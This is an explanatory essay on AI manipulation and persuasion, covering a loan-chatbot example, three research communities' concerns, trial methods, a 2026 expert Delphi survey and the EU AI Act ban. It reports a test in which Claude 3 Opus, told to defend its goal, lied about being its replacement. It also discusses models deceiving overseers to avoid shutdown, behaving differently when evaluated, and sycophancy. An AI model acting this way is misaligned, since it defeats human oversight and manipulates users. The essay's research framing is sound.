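# AI Manipulation and Persuasion as a Shared Concern of Ethicists, Security Specialists and Alignment Researchers

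## What persuasion and manipulation mean, and who worries about them

AI persuasion is the influence of artificial intelligence systems, through text, speech or images, on what people believe and do. Much of it is harmless, and some is useful, as when a chatbot talks a smoker into quitting. AI manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. The subject became a practical concern once chat assistants and companion apps came into wide use. By early 2026, hundreds of millions of people were dealing with AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks.

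Three research communities count manipulation by AI among the serious risks: AI ethicists, security specialists who study hostile influence, and alignment researchers, who study AI systems with goals their developers did not intend. The three communities share much of their vocabulary, but it is less clear that they fear the same thing or could measure it in the same way.

### Six terms and one loan

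Suppose a woman needs $10,000 to replace her car and asks her bank's chatbot which of two loans to choose. A three-year loan at 6% would cost her about $304 a month, with $950 in total interest. A five-year loan at 7% would cost about $198 a month, but with $1,880 in total interest. The bank earns more from the longer loan and has instructed the chatbot to sell it.

*Persuasion* here means any influence through communication that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, note that some scholars use the word to include force and threats, while others reserve it for honest argument. They take a middle position, in which persuasion includes both honest argument and manipulation.

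*Rational persuasion* uses reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. The chatbot might set out both loans in full, including the extra $930 in interest, and argue that the longer one suits someone whose rent takes half her pay. She can check the arithmetic and disagree. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm, since people who reason well from incomplete information sometimes choose badly. For example, her employer might be about to close without her or the chatbot knowing.

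*Manipulation* gets around or weakens her ability to reason. Suppose she has mentioned that her parents once lost their house to debt. Without writing anything false, the chatbot brings up the house in every reply until the lower monthly payment feels like the only safe choice. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives a similar example, in which someone prompts an AI system to guilt-trip a person into giving to charity.

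*Deception*, a form of manipulation, means deliberately causing a false belief. Here the chatbot deceives her by saying that the two loans cost the same in total. A fact-checker would catch that reply but not the ones about her parents' house, which is one reason tests for false statements cannot replace tests for manipulation.

*Coercion* is not a form of persuasion. The bank tells her, through the chatbot, that it will freeze her current account unless she signs for the longer loan. She may understand her position, but the threat has left her no tolerable alternative. *Nudging* changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. The application form opens with the five-year loan already ticked, and she can change it with one click. Whether such nudges are manipulative has long been disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised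 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who tells patients about a 90% survival rate because fewer would agree to surgery if they heard about a 10% fatality rate. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

Real conversations usually mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. A chatbot can do both in one reply, so anyone who counts manipulative replies needs a rule for classifying the mixed ones.

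Researchers also differ over whether the definition of manipulation should require a bad result. Google DeepMind (2026), in a post for general readers, describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the company's technical paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats manipulation as always harmful as a process, because it subverts the person's own deliberation, whether or not it leads to a harmful outcome. By that standard, the bank has wronged the borrower even if the five-year loan turns out to suit her.

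It can also be unclear whose aim is behind the influence. In the loan example, it is clearly the bank's. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases purchases or time spent on a platform. Such a system could settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulation if a person used them, even though nobody chose those tactics. Some philosophers respond by dropping the requirement of intent, while others hold designers responsible for taking too little care. The three communities attribute the aim to different sources, which partly explains why their worries differ.

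### What each community fears

Ethicists worry that a company or other actor will use an AI system that a user trusts, or has grown attached to, to exploit the user's fears or biases and obtain a purchase, a vote or another hour of attention. The user then acts on reasons that are not really their own and loses autonomy, the capacity to decide by their own reasons and values. This objection applies even if only one person is affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself because of this loss of autonomy. It also describes products that do such harm without anyone planning it, such as companion apps that developers have optimised for engagement and that can foster psychological dependence.

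Security specialists start with the sponsor, a state or another organised actor that chooses a population and a view it wants that population to hold. The sponsor's operators set up websites and accounts, often under false identities. AI systems write and translate the posts, and some real users pass them on. The harm falls on a whole society, whose members argue and vote without knowing who arranged what they read. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation partly by the actors' hidden identity or intention. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) defines "information operations" more broadly, as intentional, coordinated activities by one state to influence public opinion in another, including the output of openly state-run media.

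The content of an influence operation need not be false. Quelle and colleagues point to Russian campaigns built on the claim that Ukraine cannot win, a forecast that no fact-checker could label true or false at the time. A single post making this claim might even pass for rational persuasion, and any deception may be only about who is speaking. Security specialists also worry about *social engineering*, in which an attacker tricks a particular person into giving access or taking some action that helps the attack. For example, an attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password or making a bank transfer.

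Alignment researchers worry that an AI system may manipulate people to serve its own goals. Training can leave a system with a goal its developers did not intend, and the system could protect that goal by misleading people who might otherwise correct it or shut it down. It could give its overseers a false account of what it has done, or persuade one of them to grant it wider access. People would then lose oversight of the system, meaning their ability to check, correct and stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists deception and persuasion among seven capabilities that could contribute to such a loss of control. It defines these capabilities by a system's outputs and their effects, so the concern does not depend on machines having conscious intentions.

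The same review describes a laboratory test in which researchers instructed Claude 3 Opus to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that its operators would shut it down and replace it with a new model. When asked what had happened to the new model, Claude answered that it believed it was the new model. Because the researchers had told it to defend its goal, the test shows that a model can produce this kind of lie, but not how often one would do so without such an instruction.

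### How a randomised trial measures persuasion

The most direct way to test whether a message changes minds is a randomised trial, an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a new road toll. They recruit 1,000 adults and randomly assign 500 to a conversation in which the chatbot argues for the toll. The other 500, the control group, chat with it about cooking. Everyone then rates their support from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the treated group 58, so the effect is 8 points.

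Random assignment lets the researchers attribute those 8 points to the conversation, because the two groups differ, apart from chance, only in what the researchers gave them. If people had chosen whether to discuss the toll, those already in favour might have chosen the discussion more often. If the researchers had only compared ratings before and after, a news story about traffic could have changed everyone's ratings in the meantime. Chance differences between the groups tend to shrink as the groups grow. If individual ratings typically lie about 20 points from the average, groups of 500 give a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way, so the plausible range for the effect is 5.5 to 10.5 points.

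That figure of 20 is, loosely, the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely the answers spread around their average. Many studies report effects in this unit, which makes a trial with a seven-point scale comparable with one whose scale runs to 100. The effect in points is divided by the standard deviation, so an 8-point shift becomes 8/20, or 0.4 standard deviations. On a more divisive issue, where answers pile up at both ends of the scale, the standard deviation might be 32, and the same 8-point shift would be only 0.25 standard deviations. Readers therefore need to know the standard deviation to tell how many points people moved.

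An average effect of 8 points may mean that everybody moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest did not move. Points on a rating scale also differ from *percentage points*, which measure a change in a share, such as the share of people who sign a petition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents seven experiments together and warns that they measure effects in different ways. In one, with 108 participants, AI sabotage raised the error rate on a task by 40 percentage points. In another, with 2,190 participants, a short conversation lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 points. Because the first figure measures errors and the second measures belief, they do not show that the first system was more than twice as persuasive.

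The choice of control group matters as much as the unit. If the control group in the toll experiment had read a one-sided leaflet and averaged 55, the same chatbot's measured effect would have been 3 points instead of 8. The control group in the study by Akbulut and colleagues read information cards that also favoured one side, so the results show what a conversation adds to slanted reading.

An effect size also doesn't show how the persuasion worked. The 8 points might come from sound arguments about congestion, from invented statistics, or from both. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative". They count a model's use of manipulative techniques separately and call this its propensity. An ethicist would want to know about the techniques even if the effect were zero.

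### Why measurement became a shared question

All three communities need evidence about influence on people, but they have gathered it in different ways. Philosophical ethicists have worked largely with cases and concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry opens with ten tactics that one person might use to change another's plans, from charm to emotional blackmail, and discusses what, if anything, makes them all manipulation. Such work can help decide whether the chatbot's remarks about the lost house were manipulative, but not how often chatbots make such remarks or how many borrowers give in.

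Security specialists have mostly tracked what sponsors do and how far their material spreads, which does not show whether readers believe it. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, involving 10,500 websites and social media channels, and found AI tools in a quarter of them. It cautions that its monitoring covers only some regions and languages. When OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that promoted a bogus think tank, it judged the campaign by its low view counts, by its Telegram channels' 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and by the Breakout Scale, which grades how far an operation spreads across platforms and into real audiences.

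Some security research now tests the AI models themselves. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. Depending on the model, between 9.3% and 91.0% of responses neither repeated the claim intact nor made it worse. These results are a good guide to which models would be useful to a propagandist, but the study did not test the posts on human readers, so it doesn't show whether they would convince anyone.

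Alignment and safety researchers also often leave out human subjects, sometimes by design. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, measures whether a model tries to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. FAR.AI's researchers argue that human experiments are expensive and raise ethical problems, that simulated people are poor substitutes for real ones, and that even a low success rate would matter if the topic were a serious crime. The argument is reasonable for such topics but weaker for everyday political persuasion, where even a great many attempts may barely change opinion.

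*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes randomised trials from other ways of evaluating AI. Benchmarks assess a model's outputs without randomising any people. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, does not estimate effects on a population, and observational studies cannot support causal claims. Randomised trials can estimate population effects and support causal claims, but they take money and time, and researchers can use them only for harms they may ethically risk inflicting on volunteers. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may therefore have an incident count, a refusal rate and an effect measured in points, with no agreed way of converting one into another.

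## How 272 experts ranked manipulation in the 2026 Delphi study

Researchers can ask experts to rate harms on a common scale even when the harms have no common unit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this with a panel of 272 people who work on AI risk, covering 24 risks from job losses to AI-designed weapons. The core team came from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

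Manipulation was not one of the 24 risks, but the word appears in the definitions of five of them, and three more describe possible effects of manipulation. Readers have to infer how the experts ranked manipulation from how they ranked these eight.

### Three rounds and five levels of harm

A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds and lets them revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. This one ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Between rounds, the researchers sent out charts of the ratings, along with participants' comments explaining them. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with eminent colleagues, and the comments can help someone who has misread a definition. One participant, reconsidering who is vulnerable to false information, raised the rating for AI developers because they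 might face lawsuits and fines. The same person still doubted that the public was extremely vulnerable, reasoning that people already take in so much misinformation from television and other sources that a little more would change few minds.

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies, and 79% were based in Europe or North America. Some had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that these volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts. They also warn that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

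For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely each was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, with no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech told the experts to rate a risk by its worst harm if it could cause several kinds.

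MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the formula for mean severity, which numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and averages them, weighting each by its share of the points. If an expert gives one risk 3 points for negligible harm, 16 for minor, 31 for substantial, 29 for severe and 21 for catastrophic, the mean is 3.49. If the expert gives a second risk 2, 14, 35, 36 and 13 points, the mean is 3.44. The expert thinks catastrophe is much more likely from the first risk, but the scores are almost equal because the second has more points at the substantial and severe levels.

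The numbers in that example are invented, except for the two means, which belong to real items in the survey. Dangerous capabilities scored 3.49, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, and false information scored 3.44, with a 12.8% chance. Both relate to manipulation and were among the five most severe risks.

### Manipulation under eight headings

Saeri and colleagues took their list from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The compilers put each risk under the single heading that fitted it best, even when others fitted too, so different forms of manipulation were under different headings before any expert rated them.

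| Risk in the survey | Connection with manipulation | Experts claiming expertise | Result under business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Persuasion and manipulation are on a list that also includes weapons development and hacking | 120 | Mean severity 3.49; 21.5% chance of catastrophe; a top-three concern for 21.6% |
| False information | AI systems mislead people inadvertently, which can undermine their autonomy | 71 | Mean severity 3.44; 12.8% chance of catastrophe |
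| Disinformation and influence | People use AI to manipulate politics, opinion and behaviour on a large scale | 96 | A top-three concern for 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Personalised misinformation leaves people without shared facts | 112 | A top-three concern for 21.6% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | People use AI to cheat, blackmail or manipulate particular victims | 93 | Outside the top five for severity and for concern |
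| Overreliance | Users come to trust or depend on AI, and others can exploit that trust | 111 | 20th for severity, 8th for concern |
| Loss of autonomy | People hand over key decisions to AI or lose control of them | 127 | Outside the top five for severity and for concern |
| AI misalignment | A system may manipulate people in pursuit of its own goals | 125 | About 17% chance of catastrophe |

Saeri and colleagues give exact mean severities for only the five highest-ranked risks and present the rest in charts. Since false information came fifth, the other six risks in the table must have scored 3.44 or less. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 12%, from misalignment at 9%, and from false information at no more than 10%.

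The high score for dangerous capabilities is weak evidence about manipulation, because the definition also covers AI that can design weapons, attack computer systems or copy itself. Saeri and colleagues published five comments from experts on this risk. Two mention persuasion or manipulation, both alongside cyberattacks and biological threats. The other three are about cyberweapons, chemical and biological weapons, military drones and specialised biology models. The comments suggest that many experts were thinking mainly of weapons when they rated this item, though five selected comments are not a representative sample of the panel.

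The score for false information, 3.44, is hard to interpret for a different reason. The definition covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently, as when a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong. Yet one expert justified a high rating by citing the cost of scams in Australia, and another wrote of governments that stay in power through falsehoods. Both were describing deliberate deception, which the survey covered under other headings, so the score reflects some mixture of inadvertent and deliberate falsehoods.

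Experts could be counting different harms under the same heading. On disinformation and influence, one participant judged the danger by its effect on elections, while another pointed to deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The scale also allows very different readings. It lists election interference with widespread misinformation campaigns as only a "minor" harm in the column for democratic norms, but nationwide disinformation that leads to unrest as "severe" in the column for toxic or malicious content. An expert who followed the rule of choosing the worst applicable level would have to decide whether a campaign was likely to cause unrest.

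The scale had ten columns, for physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, malicious content, unequal treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy, but none for autonomy. The borrower whom the bank's chatbot manipulated into the more expensive loan pays an extra $930 in interest, a negligible loss on this scale. If the bank did the same to a million customers, the total would be $930 million, a severe loss. The scale doesn't count the wrong done to each customer's autonomy unless it also causes harm in one of the ten columns.

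This may help explain why overreliance ranked 20th for severity but 8th when experts chose the risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for such gaps, though the study can't separate them. The scale may miss part of what worries people, or risks outside a person's own field may seem especially striking. The second explanation is possible because everyone answered the question about top concerns, while only those who claimed the relevant expertise rated severity.

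### What the top three concerns add up to

Experts could each choose up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, at 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). The last three touch on manipulation. Their shares add up to 65.3%, but the proportion of experts who chose at least one of them may be lower, because one person could have chosen all three.

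Of the experts, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. If everyone who chose either of the last two also chose disinformation, 22.1% of the panel chose at least one of the three. If nobody chose more than one, the total is 22.1 + 21.6 + 21.6 = 65.3%. The share of the panel worried about manipulation could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds, and only a count of individual answers could narrow the range.

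Even an exact count would measure concern about manipulation imperfectly, because it would include people who chose dangerous capabilities with only bioweapons in mind and miss anyone who chose fraud, overreliance or loss of autonomy but none of the three categories counted.

An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers had a single item for "digital manipulation", so readers don't have to guess how many people chose several related answers. But that label could cover both a forged video of a politician and a chatbot that exploits a lonely user, and a rating does not show which of them a respondent had in mind. The two surveys also questioned different kinds of people, so a difference between their ratings would not show that concern had risen or fallen over time.

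### Whether the disciplines agree

The Delphi study's design makes it hard to support the claim that ethicists, security specialists and alignment researchers gave similar answers, even though the panel was large and varied and several kinds of manipulation ranked near the top.

People rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, which is the main obstacle to reading the results as agreement across fields. The 96 who rated disinformation and the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities were different, though possibly overlapping, groups. An ethicist who studies companion apps may have rated overreliance and skipped dangerous capabilities, while a researcher who studies deceptive models may have done the reverse. If specialists tend to take their own subject most seriously, every item gets a high score, and the fields appear to agree even if each thinks the others are exaggerating.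 Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially concerned about the areas they work in.

The team recruited people with technical, policy, risk-management and ethics backgrounds but reports ratings only for the panel as a whole. The supplement lists how many participants claimed expertise in each risk. These figures add up to 2,296, so the average participant claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks. Someone who ticked misalignment, overreliance and disinformation could belong to any of the three communities, so splitting the ratings by these answers would not separate the communities. To make a useful comparison, researchers would have to ask participants which field they belonged to. The question about top concerns would suit that comparison best, since everyone who answered it chose from the same 24 risks.

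Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was, and they do not claim that the panel reached a consensus on severity. They set no threshold for agreement on the severity ratings. Experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities. They also varied widely in their choices of top concerns, and little more than a quarter of the panel chose the most popular one.

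The experts agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. For these questions, the researchers counted a result as consensus only if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median on a five-point scale and enough experts chose the median itself. The panel judged AI users and affected members of the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. It gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. People who fear different risks could therefore look to the same companies and authorities for action, though these ratings, too, are not broken down by field.

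The comments also show that the experts did not fully agree on who is responsible. On loss of consensus reality, one expert held that responsibility lies mainly with the companies that deploy AI, because they choose the audience, the default settings and what to show first. Another thought that the panel had overestimated how much developers could do about polluted information while building a model, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could do more in their other role, as companies that offer AI products to the public. The distinction between developing and deploying AI matters for manipulation because a model that rarely manipulates in its developer's tests may do so often once a bank has instructed it to sell loans.

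### Two literatures and one possible concern

Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers and found that over 80% of collaborations took place within either AI safety or AI ethics. AI safety in this sense includes much of the work of alignment researchers.

How striking that figure is depends on the relative sizes of the two fields. If they had equal numbers of researchers who paired up at random, half of all collaborations would fall within a single field. If one field had 80% of the researchers, random pairing would put 68% of collaborations within a single field (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The actual figure, over 80%, is higher than both, so the split would be real in either case but much wider in the first. A lack of joint papers does not show that the fields disagree, because two groups can write about the same danger without working together and may not notice the overlap.

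Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven overlapping categories of risk in 3,550 papers from the safety and ethics literatures, none of which had manipulation in its name. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, came under safety, while the closely related problem of emotional over-reliance on AI came under ethics.

The two can reinforce each other. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion app every evening. The app agrees when he complains that his sister is against him, and he finds it more sympathetic than his friends, so he talks to it more and to them less. After some months he asks whether to lend money to a man he met online, and the app says it sounds like a kind thing to do. A safety researcher might test how often the model endorses a bad plan, and an ethicist might interview the man about his dependence on the app. Both could do their work well and still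 miss how the months of flattery affected the weight he gave to the app's advice about the loan.

There are good reasons, however, to treat sycophancy and over-reliance as separate problems. Sycophancy is a model behavior that developers can try to reduce through training, while over-reliance is a condition of the user that can arise even with a model that never flatters anyone. For example, a student may stop thinking for herself because her AI tutor is nearly always right. Neither problem is necessarily manipulation, since a sycophantic model may leave a person's beliefs unchanged and the tutor may give only sound reasons. Treating all of this as manipulation would make the concern vague and make it look more widely shared than it is.

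Separate headings cause the most trouble when one case needs evidence from several of them. In the Delphi study, an expert commenting on disinformation described romantic relationships with AI avatars run by companies or foreign states, which could win a person's love and then extract information or shift their views. The attachment belongs under overreliance, the sponsor under disinformation and the extraction of secrets perhaps under fraud. Another participant, rating fraud and targeted manipulation, noted that the answer was much the same as for disinformation. Both participants saw one problem behind several headings, but they could not rate it in one place in the survey.

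Neither study of the literature settles whether the three communities share a concern, partly because both compare safety with ethics and leave out security research as a separate field. The expert's avatar is an example of how their concerns could overlap. Any of the three might study it, depending on whether a company, a foreign state or the AI system itself was exploiting the attachment. In each case, researchers would need to know how much more readily people give in to an AI they are attached to. The remedies would still differ, and so might the case for limiting the underlying capability. OpenAI, Google and the European code for AI developers have taken different positions on such a limit.

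## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI and the case from autonomy

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, lists the kinds of AI that nobody may sell or use in the EU, beginning with AI that manipulates people or exploits the vulnerable. Like the ethicists, the EU's lawmakers wanted to protect people's autonomy. But the ban applies only when manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, whereas many ethicists think manipulation wrongs a person even if no further harm follows.

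### The four conditions of the ban

A practice must meet four conditions to fall under Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that as their objective. The distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give examples of each condition. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

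The European Commission's first draft of the law covered only subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly for a viewer to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques through amendments. Without those amendments, the ban would hardly touch chatbots, which mostly influence people through words they can read. For example, a bank's chatbot might keep mentioning the house a borrower's parents lost to debt so that she will choose a five-year loan over a cheaper three-year one. These messages aren't subliminal, but the Commission gives messages tailored to a person's data or weaknesses as an example of a manipulative technique.

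Its example of a *deceptive* technique is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to scam someone. A system can also be deceptive in the legal sense without anyone intending it, if it learned to deceive because that improved its performance. Ordinary factual errors may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system away from sensitive uses such as health and elections.

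Article 5(1)(b) bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique the system uses. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and an algorithm that advertises predatory loans in poor postcodes. Heavy debt or temporary unemployment may count as a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness doesn't count because anyone may experience it, so a company that exploits a lonely adult could break only the general ban on manipulation. A bank that manipulates a borrower could also break only the general ban, unless it targeted her because of her debts.

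*Distortion* means that the technique appreciably weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider the likely effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they may consider a particular person when the manipulation is highly personal. The borrower would need that exception, since remarks about a lost house would not sway most customers. The distortion condition also left a gap in the ban. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concluded that the ban did not cover systems that generate fake nude images of real people, because they do not manipulate the victims into doing anything.

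*Significant harm* can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission suggests weighing how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. The borrower's extra $930 in interest comes to $15.50 a month over five years, which is probably not significant. Doing the same to a million customers might not make it significant, because the Commission says the effect on each individual must also be significant. A bank could therefore manipulate its customers into paying an extra $930 million and perhaps stay outside the ban, while a chatbot that pushed one customer into ruinous debt might fall under it.

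The harm condition also makes the ban hard to apply to influence operations. A voter who changes her mind about a war after reading a hundred fake posts has suffered no injury, illness or financial loss. The Commission mentions harm to society mainly as something that can accompany these individual harms. It reviewed 3,791 reported AI incidents for its 2026 report and found that a significant number involved political disinformation, but it thought only some of the systems behind them might meet all the conditions of Article 5.

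### Enforcement by December 2026

The bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Commission reported that there was still no practical experience with the bans. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because they had no cases to judge it by.

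The AI Office, national authorities and a separate supervisor for the EU's own institutions now share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle everything else outside the EU's institutions. If a bank built its loan chatbot on another company's model, a borrower's complaint would go to a national authority, while a complaint about a companion persona from a company that trains its own models would go to the AI Office, which has opened an online complaint tool.

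Member states have been slow to set up national authorities. They had to name their contact points by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026. Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts.

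In October 2026, Euronews reported on a dispute over incidents at AI laboratories in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. If that was the first test of enforcement, the manipulation ban had probably not yet produced a prominent case. A separate part of the Act, with its own code of practice, requires developers of the most advanced models to address large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation.

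The list of banned practices has grown to nine, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

### Three accounts of what makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the chatbot's remarks about the house. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. The borrower can read every word, but she takes the remarks for sympathy and doesn't know that they follow a sales instruction. If she knew, she could discount them, as people discount a salesman's compliments. Because she doesn't, her decision is less her own than she thinks.

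This account misses cases in which people see through an influence and still give in to it. Suppose the borrower works out what the chatbot is doing, but the thought of her parents' house keeps her awake until she signs. Many people would still call this manipulation, even though nothing is hidden from her any more. Guilt trips often work this way. The European Commission notes that the EU ban also covers people who are aware of an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it.

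Robert Noggle looks instead at the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. In his view, beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation and attention should go to what matters. A manipulator tries to make another person fall short of these standards, as the manipulator understands them. The borrower's dread is out of proportion to a $10,000 car loan, and the bank knows it, so the remarks are manipulative whether or not she sees through them. If her sister brought up the same house because she thought the danger was real, that would not be manipulation.

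But if the borrower's job is insecure and the lower monthly payment might save her from default, her fear is appropriate. It is then hard to find any manipulation on Noggle's account, even though the chatbot would have made the same remarks to a customer whose job was secure.

On Michael Klenk's account, the chatbot manipulates the borrower in every version of the story, including this one. He defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer wants a result and chooses a method without caring whether it shows the other person reasons to go along. The chatbot mentions the house because doing so sells loans, regardless of whether the danger is real.

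The main difficulty with Klenk's account is that it seems to include too much. A supermarket that plays slow music to get shoppers to buy more is not offering them reasons either. This is arguably mild manipulation, but few people would want to ban it. The broader a definition is, the more a law that uses it needs a further condition, such as significant harm, to pick out the serious cases.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

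Suppose the bank told its chatbot to sell the longer loan, but nobody told it to mention the house. The engineers rewarded the chatbot for signed contracts, and during training it found remarks that frighten people with debt in their family.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, like Noggle, treat manipulation as something a person does on purpose, so their accounts require a human manipulator. The bank's managers are the obvious candidates, but they may never have imagined such remarks. One could accuse them of negligence for releasing a system they had not tested properly, but negligence is different from manipulation, and the charge would describe little of what happened to the borrower.

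Klenk's account adapts more easily. It requires something that pursues a result and selects its methods by whether they work, and a system trained to maximise signatures fits that description without having an inner life. What matters to the borrower is that the remarks were selected without regard to whether they gave her good reasons. That holds even if "careless" is the wrong word for a chatbot, which may not be able to care.

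The law is similar, even though Article 5 contains the word "purposefully". The European Commission reads the word as describing the technique, which must be designed to undermine free choice or objectively aim to do so. A system can therefore break the ban if it learned to manipulate from its training data or because human raters rewarded the results. Incidental manipulation does not count, provided the company has taken suitable precautions. One stray remark about a lost house would be incidental. If the chatbot made such remarks repeatedly because they raised sales, the bank would struggle to defend them as incidental.

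One of the Commission's examples, which reflects a concern of alignment researchers, is a system that learns to recognise when people are evaluating it, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission calls this especially dangerous because it defeats human oversight, and thinks the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely. The example fits the rest of Article 5 rather loosely, because the system deceives its evaluators and presumably distorts their decision to approve it, while any harm would come later and fall on others. Article 5 does allow for harm to another person, so the ban could arguably apply, but no court has tested this argument.

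### Process harm and outcome harm

*Process harm* is the wrong that manipulation does to someone's reasoning, and *outcome harm* is the harm that follows from the resulting decision, such as lost money or illness. If the five-year loan turned out to suit the borrower, many ethicists would still say that the bank had wronged her, but Article 5 would not apply.

The European Commission explains the ban largely in terms of process harm. It writes that manipulation can reduce people to "mere tools" for others' ends, and it appeals to human dignity, which includes individual autonomy. But the legal test differs from this rationale, because the Commission treats a system as outside the ban if it isn't likely to cause significant harm.

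There are practical arguments for this. The Commission holds that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because violations carry the highest fines. The AI Act also follows the logic of product safety law, which deals with injuries and losses. An inspector can add up interest payments much more easily than they can establish how a customer reasoned, although Google DeepMind has begun to test for process harm directly. EU consumer law also covers some milder cases. It forbids misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm, and even accurate information can count as misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. The borrower might do better with a complaint under consumer law than with one under the AI Act.

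The ethicists' strongest answer, I think, would be that outcome harm often comes too late or too thinly spread for anyone to notice.

The Commission notes that psychological harm may build up over time and not be apparent at first. A rule that applies only to significant harm gives a company little reason to stop a tactic that costs each customer $930, or one that slightly weakens each user's judgement every day for years. Consumer law helps against such tactics only when someone is selling something.

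### How hidden aims changed 233 people's choices

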